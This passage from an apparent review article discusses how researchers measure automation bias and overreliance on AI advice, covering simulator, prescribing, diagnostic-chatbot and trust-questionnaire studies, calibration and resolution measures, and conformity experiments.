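Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick set the pattern for these experiments in 1999 with their study of 80 students, described earlier. Each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

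Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that people with the aid missed about 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3%. The difference, about 38 percentage points, measures automation bias. The task was easy enough that an attentive person rarely missed an event, so the aid explains nearly all the omission errors.

On six other occasions, the aid told students to do something that the map or gauges contradicted. Skitka reports that they obeyed an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), and that only one student never obeyed. The 65% figure has no control, because people without the aid receive no wrong instructions to follow. Commission errors can have a control only when unaided people might take the same wrong action for their own reasons. Aviation Today describes a cockpit study like this. In it, 75% of crews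 with automatic sensing equipment wrongly shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists, so the equipment accounts for 50 of the 75 percentage points.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and action in a related simulator trial. Virtually all shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

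### Wrong and missing alerts in prescribing

Prescribing medicines is much harder than watching gauges, so the control group matters more. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 Australian medical students in their last two years prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly dangerous for them. Students could look up any medicine in a standard reference, and the researchers told them to check the system's alerts against it because the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong.

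Every student had three patients in each of the three conditions. One condition had no alerts. In another, the system correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the third, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
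| Prescribing errors of all kinds | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct alerts thus cut the total number of errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised it by 86.6%. Both percentages understate the alerts' effects because the totals include 314 slips, mostly in transcription, that were unrelated to the errors planted in the experiment. Excluding those slips, correct alerts cut errors by three-quarters, from 183 to 46, and incorrect alerts nearly tripled them, to 506.

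Lyell and colleagues also report that students missed 28.7% more dangerous medicines when the system failed to flag them. This is a difference in percentage points, from 49.1% with no system to 77.8%. Using the 77.8% alone to measure automation bias would greatly overestimate it, because students missed almost half of the dangerous medicines even without a system.

With incorrect alerts, omission errors were more common than commission errors, but subtracting the control also reverses this order. Few students withheld a safe medicine without being prompted to, so automation bias was 56.9 points for commission errors, twice the figure for omission errors.

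The missing alert may not explain all of the 28.7 points. Each patient whose dangerous medicine went unflagged also had a false alert on another medicine, and a student who acted on the false alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. An experiment that planted only one failure per patient could separate the two effects.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Wrong advice can do two different things to a person's judgement. It can make the person worse at telling a dangerous medicine from a safe one, or it can make the person more or less willing to call something dangerous. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, gives each of these its own number. It uses the hit rate, which is how often people say "yes" when the signal is there, and the false alarm rate, which is how often they say "yes" when it isn't:

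sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 69% about 0.5 and 84% about 1. A sensitivity of zero means the person cannot tell signal from noise. A low or negative criterion means the person says "yes" readily. In an invented example, a physician reads tracings alone and then with one of two programs.

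| | Says "fibrillation" when it is present | Says "fibrillation" when it is absent | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| With program A | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| With program B | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

Both programs raise the share of fibrillation that the physician catches to 84%. Program A does this only by making the physician more willing to diagnose fibrillation, which also causes many more false alarms. Program B helps the physician distinguish tracings that show fibrillation from those that don't.

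The same calculation applies to the prescribing experiment if "yes" means withholding a medicine. The results are most informative when divided by what the student saw on the screen.

| | Withheld the dangerous medicine | Withheld the safe medicine | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert system | 50.9% | 7.4% | 1.47 | 0.71 |
| System on, alert shown | 91.7% | 64.3% | 1.02 | −0.88 |
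| System on, no alert shown | 22.2% | 5.3% | 0.85 | 1.19 |

The alerts mostly moved the criterion. Students became far more willing to withhold a medicine when they saw an alert and less willing when they did not. This is sensible up to a point, since an alert from an accurate system is a good reason to suspect a medicine. Sensitivity also fell, which is harder to defend. Whether or not they saw an alert, students distinguished dangerous medicines from safe ones less well than students did without the system, as one would expect if they looked things up less.

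These figures are rough because they pool everyone's answers. A class in which some students obeyed every alert and the rest checked as carefully as ever would show a similar drop. The two numbers would still be useful in a study of lasting effects that tested people without alerts after they had used them for a year. Lower sensitivity would suggest they had lost skill, while a shifted criterion would suggest they could still tell the medicines apart but had become more or less cautious.

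### Obeying an alarm and relaxing without one

Researchers who study alarms call it compliance when an operator acts because the alarm sounds. They use "reliance" more narrowly, to mean carrying on without checking when the alarm is quiet. An operator can show a lot of one and little of the other, depending on how the alarm tends to fail.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, asked 68 people to watch for drone collisions with the help of a warning aid. One version of the aid was prone to miss dangers, and the other was prone to false alarms. People complied more with the miss-prone aid when it sounded, and they relied more on the other when it was quiet. This makes sense, because a warning is more believable from an aid that rarely gives false alarms, and silence is more reassuring from an aid that sounds at the slightest sign of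 danger.

False alarms are usually more noticeable than misses in everyday settings, which alone could have produced the difference. Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of failure equally noticeable and still found the difference. Trust fell by a similar amount with both aids, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown that people were behaving in opposite ways. An experiment that plants only false alerts measures compliance, and its results should not be used to predict what people will overlook when the system is silent.

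### Physicians given flawed advice by a chatbot

Chatbots usually give an answer, so trials with language models mostly test commission errors. In the trial with physicians in Pakistan described earlier, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, half of the participants were offered ChatGPT suggestions with errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. After statistical adjustment, the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower than the other group (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

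The 14-point drop is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the drop in those averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

However, the comparison group in this trial received correct advice rather than no advice. The 14 points therefore combine the harm done by wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones. Suppose physicians would score 50% on the three altered cases without advice, 80% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. The trial would show a gap of 35 points, of which only five would be automation bias. The real division is unknown because the trial did not measure how physicians performed without advice.

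*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used the same format to test a remedy. All 72 physicians could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

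The ratings behind the lights came from three other language models. The physicians may have scored higher because the lights prompted them to think again, or because they followed the lights as others had followed ChatGPT. To find out which, the researchers would have to plant errors in the lights as well.

### The wider evidence

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies published since 2015, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven were in healthcare, and the rest were in fields such as finance, national security and public administration. The most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. Without a control group, this measure also counts mistakes that people would have made without the advice.

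Dratsch and colleagues found some of the largest effects in a study of mammograms, which Romeo and Conti include. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, these drops are measured from performance with correct advice, as in the first ChatGPT trial, and probably exaggerate the harm relative to unaided reading.

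Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. The mammogram results support this for commission errors, but experienced and inexperienced readers made similar numbers of omission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experience may help people recognise a bad recommendation without making them search more carefully when they receive none.

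Some of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, on whether to end teachers' contracts, people followed an algorithm's advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. In two others, people mainly accepted recommendations that agreed with their existing opinions. Whether an experiment finds automation bias can therefore depend on whether the planted error fits what participants already think.

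### How often, when and how plainly the advice is wrong

Experimenters have planted errors at very different rates. The flight simulator's aid failed 12 times over about 100 events. In the mammogram study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and in the two ChatGPT trials, half the advice in the altered sets was wrong. Frequent errors give people reason to become suspicious during the session. Lyell and colleagues note earlier evidence that people are more prone to automation bias when the automation is highly accurate. If so, experiments in which half the advice is wrong could underestimate how likely people are to accept a single rare mistake, even though they produce many more mistakes in total.

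The same set of errors can also produce more or less automation bias depending on where the experimenter puts them. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues that Romeo and Conti summarise, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility.

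The length of the session may also contribute. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out that participants in typical experiments make a long series of similar decisions, which could itself make them complacent. A physician who consults a chatbot about one puzzling patient a day doesn't face that repetition.

Even a heavily reliant person may notice a glaring error, but if an error is so subtle that nobody could find it, the unaided group will fail as well and no automation bias can appear. Pharmacists and doctors helped Lyell and colleagues design errors that were unambiguous and serious, yet unaided students missed half of them. One study in Romeo and Conti's review found that omissions in the advice are harder to notice than false alarms.

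Strong language models make these choices more awkward because they make few mistakes on the kind of written case that fits into an experiment. Suppose wrong advice raises the share of wrong answers from 50% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an experimenter needs about 170 judgements of cases with wrong advice, and as many from an unaided group. If half of the advice is wrong, 57 physicians judging six cases each can provide the 170 judgements with wrong advice. If the experimenter waits for natural errors and the model errs on one case in 50, the same number of judgements would require about 1,400 physicians, again with six cases each. Real studies need larger samples because one physician's answers tend to resemble each other.

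Estimates from small numbers of errors can be very imprecise. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a model gave a biased response, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio was 46, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 5,868, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain.

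Planting errors gives researchers enough errors to study, but those errors may be unrealistic. A physician who knows the disease may easily spot an error that a researcher wrote into a case, whereas a strong model's own errors probably fall on cases that physicians also find difficult. One compromise is to collect a very large number of the model's answers and build the experiment around the wrong ones. The errors are then genuine, though participants still see them far more often than they would at work.

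### Making people think before they see the advice

Experiments with planted errors are also the usual way to test remedies. Skitka tested the simplest ones in a second simulator study with 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training. But they missed as many of the events that the aid failed to announce as the students with ordinary training did.

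Cognitive forcing goes further than a reminder by changing the procedure so that people have to think about a case, or at least have time to, before they use the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Depending on the version, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion at once with an explanation, and some of these also saw how confident the AI was. Another group had no AI.

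| | No AI | Immediate suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On the meals where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions immediately scored 41 percentage points lower than people without the AI. Cognitive forcing narrowed this gap by 19 points, to 22. Over all the meals, cognitive forcing made no significant difference.

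On the meals where the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat less likely to accept both good and bad advice, and good advice was three times as common. If the AI had been wrong on only one meal in ten and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered the overall score. The five-point difference is a rough estimate, but it shows that a remedy's value depends on how often the experimenter makes the advice wrong.

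People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Both findings matter outside the laboratory, where users can often choose a quicker tool.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest themselves. In one study 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people who saw explanations immediately still accepted most of the wrong suggestions. The results may differ because anyone can check a proposed path by adding up its steps, while a layperson has little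 way to check an estimate of carbohydrate content.

These experiments show that a change in procedure can make people accept fewer wrong suggestions while it is in force, but not that people became better at judging meals or networks. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, and each participant worked through two blocks of questions, usually with a different kind of help in each. Some people would have had the AI in the first block and no help in the second. Comparing them with people who began without the AI would have been a small test of carry-over, but the analysis Buçinca and colleagues describe does not separate the two orders.

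It is also unknown whether the procedure would keep working. De Jong suspects that people who see the same prompt every day will learn to click through it, as they do with security warnings. If so, a procedure that worked for 15 minutes could fail within weeks, even if people's own judgement hadn't changed. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors again after weeks of ordinary use, and also give people some cases with neither the advice nor the prompt.

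## Questionnaires, surveys and the calibration of trust

Experiments with planted errors record what people do with advice. Researchers usually ask people what they think of the system that gives it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire. Questionnaires are cheap, and people can answer the same one again a year later, but their answers may not reveal a lasting change. Someone can report the same trust as before while relying on a system more, or feel as capable as ever after losing a skill.

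### The most widely used trust scale

The trust scale that researchers use most often comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) and appeared in a journal in 2000. Jian and colleagues wanted to base a questionnaire on what people mean by "trust" instead of on a theory of it. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics first sorted a long list of words by whether they had anything to do with trust. Another 120 people then rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust, and 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs and rated how similar they were. Jian and colleagues grouped the words that people found similar and wrote statements to match the groups.

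The questionnaire has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as statements that the system is deceptive, that the person is wary of it, or that what it does will cause harm. Seven are positive, such as statements that the system is reliable, that the person has confidence in it, or that the person knows it well. To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

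None of this work involved a machine that the participants had used, and Jian and colleagues tested single words, not the finished statements. As a further check, they recommended making a system worse and seeing whether people both relied on it less and gave it lower scores. One of the statements, about how well the respondent knows the system, is also a poor measure of trust. A physician who has worked with an ECG program for ten years and learned to doubt it will still report knowing it well, which raises the trust score.

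Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because people's ratings of how closely words related to each had a correlation of about −0.95. Words that people closely associated with trust, such as "honesty", were also the ones they considered furthest from distrust. This doesn't show that a person who trusts a system has no distrust of it.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one system performing well and the other badly, and rated both. The bad chatbot, for instance, stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Ratings differed clearly between good and bad systems, with average trust at 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. But the correlation between trust and distrust was only −0.70, and a single score fitted the answers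 poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on one of the usual tests.

Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against combining the two scores. Someone who has barely used a chatbot might answer 2 to every statement, while someone who trusts it for poems but distrusts it for references might answer 6 to every statement. Their combined scores would be 3.7 and 4.3, both close to the middle of the scale, even though their views are very different. The case for two scores isn't settled, however, because people sometimes misread negatively worded statements, and this alone can make the negative answers look like a separate attitude.

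Other validation studies are mostly favourable but share a weakness. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 validation of the scale and a three-item short form, 270 people read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. Trust scores differed between the good and bad versions by more than one and a half standard deviations, and they predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendation. But people reported this intention on the same questionnaire and had no actual recommendation to follow, so the study did not test whether trust scores predict behaviour. The short form is useful because researchers can give it several times in a session without much interruption.

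Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original scale is skewed toward positive ratings, so an average of 5 may partly reflect the wording. This bias matters less when researchers compare two groups that answered the same questions than when they use the score to decide whether people trust a system too much. Some researchers have written new scales for particular uses, such as Kopka and colleagues (2025), whose scale for AI health advice measures trust and distrust separately.

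### Scales of dependence on chatbots

Dependence scales cover a person's relationship with chatbots in general, not the qualities of one system. One such scale, the 12-item LLM-D12, measures instrumental dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for decisions and mental work, and relational dependence, which means treating it as a companion. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation on 387 regular users with an average age of 25. There is also a Spanish version (2026), and at least three other scales of dependence on chatbots or generative AI appeared in 2025.

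Distinguishing the two kinds is useful because a programmer who asks a chatbot about every function and a lonely person who talks to one every evening need different kinds of help. But validating a scale mainly means checking that people's answers are consistent and that their scores correlate as expected with other questionnaires. To learn whether the scores predict over-reliance, researchers would have to give people the questionnaire, then plant errors in a chatbot's advice and see whether high scorers accept more of them. No one seems to have run that test on these scales yet.

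In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency about automation, then had them monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. Lee and See report that in one condition, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The questionnaire would therefore have been a poor way to identify careless monitors in that condition. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this needs more research.

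### Calibration and resolution

A high trust score is a problem only if the trust is unwarranted. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Distrust in this sense differs from the suspicion that the negative statements in Jian's scale measure.

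They add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a system's performance varies widely but the person's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A physician whose trust is highly specific might trust an ECG program to measure heart rate but not to name a rhythm, and might trust it less after an electrode comes loose.

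An invented example shows why calibration isn't enough. A program reads 100 tracings, 50 clear and 50 noisy. For each tracing, two physicians each state how likely the program is to be right.

| | Clear tracings | Noisy tracings | All tracings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's accuracy | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| Physician A's average trust | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Physician B's average trust | 95% | 65% | 80% |
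| Either physician's accuracy alone | 78% | 76% | 77% |

The simplest measure of calibration compares the averages:

calibration gap = average stated trust − actual accuracy

The gap is zero for both physicians. But A trusts the program 16 points too little on clear tracings and 16 points too much on noisy ones, and the two errors cancel out. B is only one point out on each. A rough measure of resolution brings out the difference:

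resolution = difference in trust between the two kinds of case / difference in accuracy

This is 0/32, or zero, for A and 30/32, or 0.94, for B.

The difference affects patients. Suppose both physicians know how accurate they are alone and rely on whichever they expect to be right more often, their own reading or the program's. A expects the program to do better on every tracing, so A always follows it and gets 80 right. B follows it on the clear tracings, getting 48 right, and reads the noisy ones unaided, getting 38 right, for a total of 86. A study that reported only average trust would describe both physicians as perfectly calibrated.

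Researchers who have no trust ratings sometimes compare the accuracy of advice with how often people follow it, which can mislead in the same way. Suppose a physician cannot tell the program's right diagnoses from its wrong ones and follows it on 80% of clear tracings and 80% of noisy ones. The physician's overall following rate equals the program's accuracy, but the physician still accepts about 14 of the 18 wrong diagnoses on noisy tracings and rejects nearly ten correct ones on clear tracings.

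How often someone should follow advice depends on how good their own judgement is as well as on the system's accuracy, so people should not aim for a following rate equal to that accuracy. Physician B does better than A by relying on the program for only half of the tracings, although it is right on 80% of them. A stated probability, however, can sensibly be compared with accuracy.

Scores on Jian's trust scale are hard to use for calibration, because nobody knows what level of accuracy should correspond to a 5.2 out of 7. Researchers can only check whether scores rise and fall with a system's performance. Even people's direct estimates of a system's reliability may not predict whether they follow its advice. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

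### Two surveys about AI and critical thinking

Two surveys from 2025 often come up in discussions of whether AI is weakening people's thinking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs, who used generative AI at work. The workers described 936 real tasks they had used it for. For each task, they reported whether they had thought critically, how much effort this took compared with working without AI, and how confident they were in themselves and in the AI.

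Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. They mostly said thinking took less effort with AI. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking facts, fitting the AI's output into their work and overseeing the result.

These associations are about individual tasks, so they are more informative than answers to a general question about AI. But the survey doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may be confident in AI on routine tasks, which need little critical thinking. Someone who didn't check an answer may also say afterwards that they had confidence in it, because this makes not checking sound reasonable. Less effort is also not always a loss. A worker who spends ten minutes checking a good summary instead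 of an hour writing one may have thought about the right things.

For *AI Tools in Society*, Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviewed 50. The survey questions covered how often people used AI tools, how much they handed over mental work such as remembering and deciding (cognitive offloading), and how they evaluated information. People who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68. AI use correlated with offloading at 0.72, and offloading correlated with critical thinking at −0.75. Younger people reported more dependence on AI and scored lower on critical thinking.

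Gerlich interprets the results as showing that using AI leads people to offload thinking, which weakens their critical thinking. The figures are consistent with this, but also with the reverse, that people who dislike effortful thinking turn to AI. Age or education could also affect both AI use and critical thinking. The correlations are unusually strong. A correlation of −0.68 would mean that AI use accounted for 46% of the variation in critical thinking scores, more than one would expect for a skill that people develop over many years. Some of the association may come from the questionnaire itself, since people who see themselves as careful thinkers might report both less reliance on AI and more checking of sources.

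Both surveys questioned people once, so neither can show that anyone's thinking changed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Gerlich when they warn that people who depend on AI to think for them risk losing the skill and motivation to solve problems alone. The warning may be right, but to support it, researchers would at least need to measure the same people before and after they started using AI.

### When ratings and behaviour diverge

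Several experiments recorded both what people reported and what they did. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug company stocks as investments, discussed them with a chatbot, and ranked them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and the evidence supported more than one order. For half of the people, the chatbot framed its arguments around their personal circumstances and values.

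This personalisation raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move toward the chatbot's ranking. It made no detectable difference to how people rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, correctness or intelligence, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. However, people who received personalised arguments reported feeling more influenced. The question about influence therefore seems to have picked up a partial awareness of the effect that the trust questions missed.

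Rahman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which trust stayed the same while reliance rose as tasks became more complex and uncertain. This makes sense if people rely on a machine partly because they have no better option. A physician may trust an ECG program no more on a difficult tracing than on an easy one, but still rely on it more because they are less sure of their own reading.

Trust is related to behaviour. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier in a fictional city. A chatbot then argued against the experts. Most of the people who had approved the budget changed their decision, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to follow it. But people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the chatbot's competence less and relied on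 it more, the opposite of what a researcher would have expected from their trust scores alone.

### Whether people can tell how much they hand over

The results of *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) are less dramatic than the claim, made in some 2026 reports, that people cannot sense how much of their thinking they hand over to AI. *The give-up reflex*, an online lesson about working with AI, attributes this claim to the study, which dates from May 2026, and tells readers that people "can't feel it".

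Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 experienced freelance programmers to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Software recorded their screens and keystrokes, and a language model divided the recordings into steps. For each step done with AI, the model then wrote out the steps that an average programmer would have needed without it. The offloading score is the share of steps saved:

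offloading score = (steps without AI − steps observed) / steps without AI

If a programmer took 150 steps and would have needed 250 without AI, the score is 100/250, or 0.4.

People under time pressure tend to rely more on tools, so a good measure of reliance should be higher for the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.45 in that group and 0.31 in the four-hour group. Self-reported ratings of mental demand hardly differed, at 3.63 and 3.56 out of 7, but they measure effort rather than reliance. A programmer with an hour to finish may hand over more work and still find the task just as demanding because of the hurry.

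The programmers also estimated how much of the thinking they had done themselves and how far the result felt like their own work. Those with higher offloading scores tended to attribute more of the thinking to the AI (a correlation of 0.23) and to feel less ownership of the result (−0.37). With only 40 people, the first correlation could easily be chance, but the second probably isn't. The programmers therefore had at least some sense of how much they had handed over. Trust had almost no relationship with the score, but the trust ratings varied too little to show much of one, because 35 of the 40 programmers gave their tools one of the top two ratings.

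The offloading score is an estimate. It relies on steps being a fair measure of thinking and on a language model's account of what an average programmer would have done. When 20 of the programmers reviewed some of these accounts of their own work, they rated about 85% of the steps at least passable. A weak correlation between people's impressions and the score could therefore be partly due to errors in the score.

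### Overrating one's own performance

There is stronger evidence that people misjudge how well they do with AI. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT. They got about three more questions right than an earlier comparison group who had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, gave similar results.

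In most tests of this kind, the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. This pattern disappeared when people used AI, and they overestimated their scores whatever their level. One likely reason is that the answers came partly from the chatbot, so people couldn't use their own sense of difficulty to judge whether an answer was right. The size of the overestimate must also depend on the chatbot's accuracy. If it had answered almost every question correctly, the same guesses would have been about right, even though people would have been no better at judging their own work.

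People who have used AI can underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Every group underestimated its score on average. The gap was 0.93 questions for people who had not used AI and 0.53 for people who had used it without any added feedback or reward. The differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

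The same experiment measured a form of resolution: the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, again with no clear difference between the groups. As with the two physicians, people's average prediction can be nearly correct whether or not they know which of their answers to doubt.

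### What people can report about lasting change

Surveys are a good way to study a habit of deferring. Researchers can ask physicians how often they look at the program's diagnosis before reading the tracing, whether they would try a difficult tracing without it, and why they use it. The reasons are hard to get in any other way. Some of the programmers whom Padmakumar and colleagues studied had handed over a lot of work and afterwards understood little of their own code. Four of the seven who gave reasons said they could have done the task themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time. In another group, which had also handed over a lot but understood the code well, five of 11 had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. These numbers are too small to show that the two groups differed, but counting how often the programmers used AI would not have revealed these reasons.

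Repeated panels, in which the same people answer the same questions every few months, can show whether such habits grow. They can also show which change came first, for instance whether people started using AI more before or after they lost confidence in their own work. This would rule out some of the explanations that the surveys by Lee and by Gerlich leave open, but not all, since a new job could change both AI use and confidence. A rise in trust over a year may also mean only that the program has improved, or that the people who disliked it have stopped answering.

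*Long-term Measurements* (2026) treats questionnaires as a starting point for studying the long-term effects of AI. It also discusses using a language model to estimate people's scores from their writing, so that researchers could follow many people without repeatedly interrupting them. The paper warns that these estimates can be poor measures of the trait. People who write with chatbots are particularly difficult to assess this way, because a change in their language may come from the chatbot.

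Surveys are least reliable for measuring skill. If many physicians say they have become worse at reading ECGs, that doesn't establish that their unaided reading has declined. They may have read about deskilling and assumed it applies to them, or noticed mistakes they were always making. Physicians who think they read as well as ever could also be wrong, and those who have not read a tracing without the program for two years have had no recent chance to find out. Reports of decline are still a good reason to test physicians, and the self-doubt may also affect how they work, since people who doubt themselves may defer more.

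## Conformity experiments that separated compliance from changed belief

People sometimes go along with advice they don't believe. Psychologists who study group pressure have been trying since the 1950s to distinguish this from real agreement. They call it public compliance when someone outwardly agrees with a group but keeps a different view, and private acceptance when the person adopts the group's view.

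### Agreeing aloud and agreeing in private

Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines in a group whose other members were secretly working with him. On some trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) recounts that only a quarter of participants never went along with them. In one of Asch's experiments, people who answered aloud gave the group's wrong answer on 43% of these trials, and people who answered privately did so on 12.5%. A control group that faced no pressure made errors on 1%. The difference of 30.5 percentage points between public and private answers measures compliance. The difference of 11.5 points between private answers and the control group's errors measures acceptance, since people who answered privately had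 nothing to gain from the group by agreeing.

Pressure that produces compliance can hinder acceptance. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes an early experiment in which seventh-grade pupils heard a message that contradicted their opinions about comic books, then wrote essays giving their views. Kelman pressed some pupils to support the message and promised them an attractive reward, but left others much freer to choose. The pupils under pressure supported the message more in their essays, but the freer pupils changed their opinions more on a separate questionnaire.

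Kelman later decided that two categories were too few and proposed three processes of influence. In compliance, people accept influence to gain approval or a reward, and they act on it only when the source can observe them. In identification, they accept it to maintain a relationship with the source, and they act on it when that relationship is on their minds. In internalization, they accept it because it fits their own values, and they act on it whenever the issue comes up.

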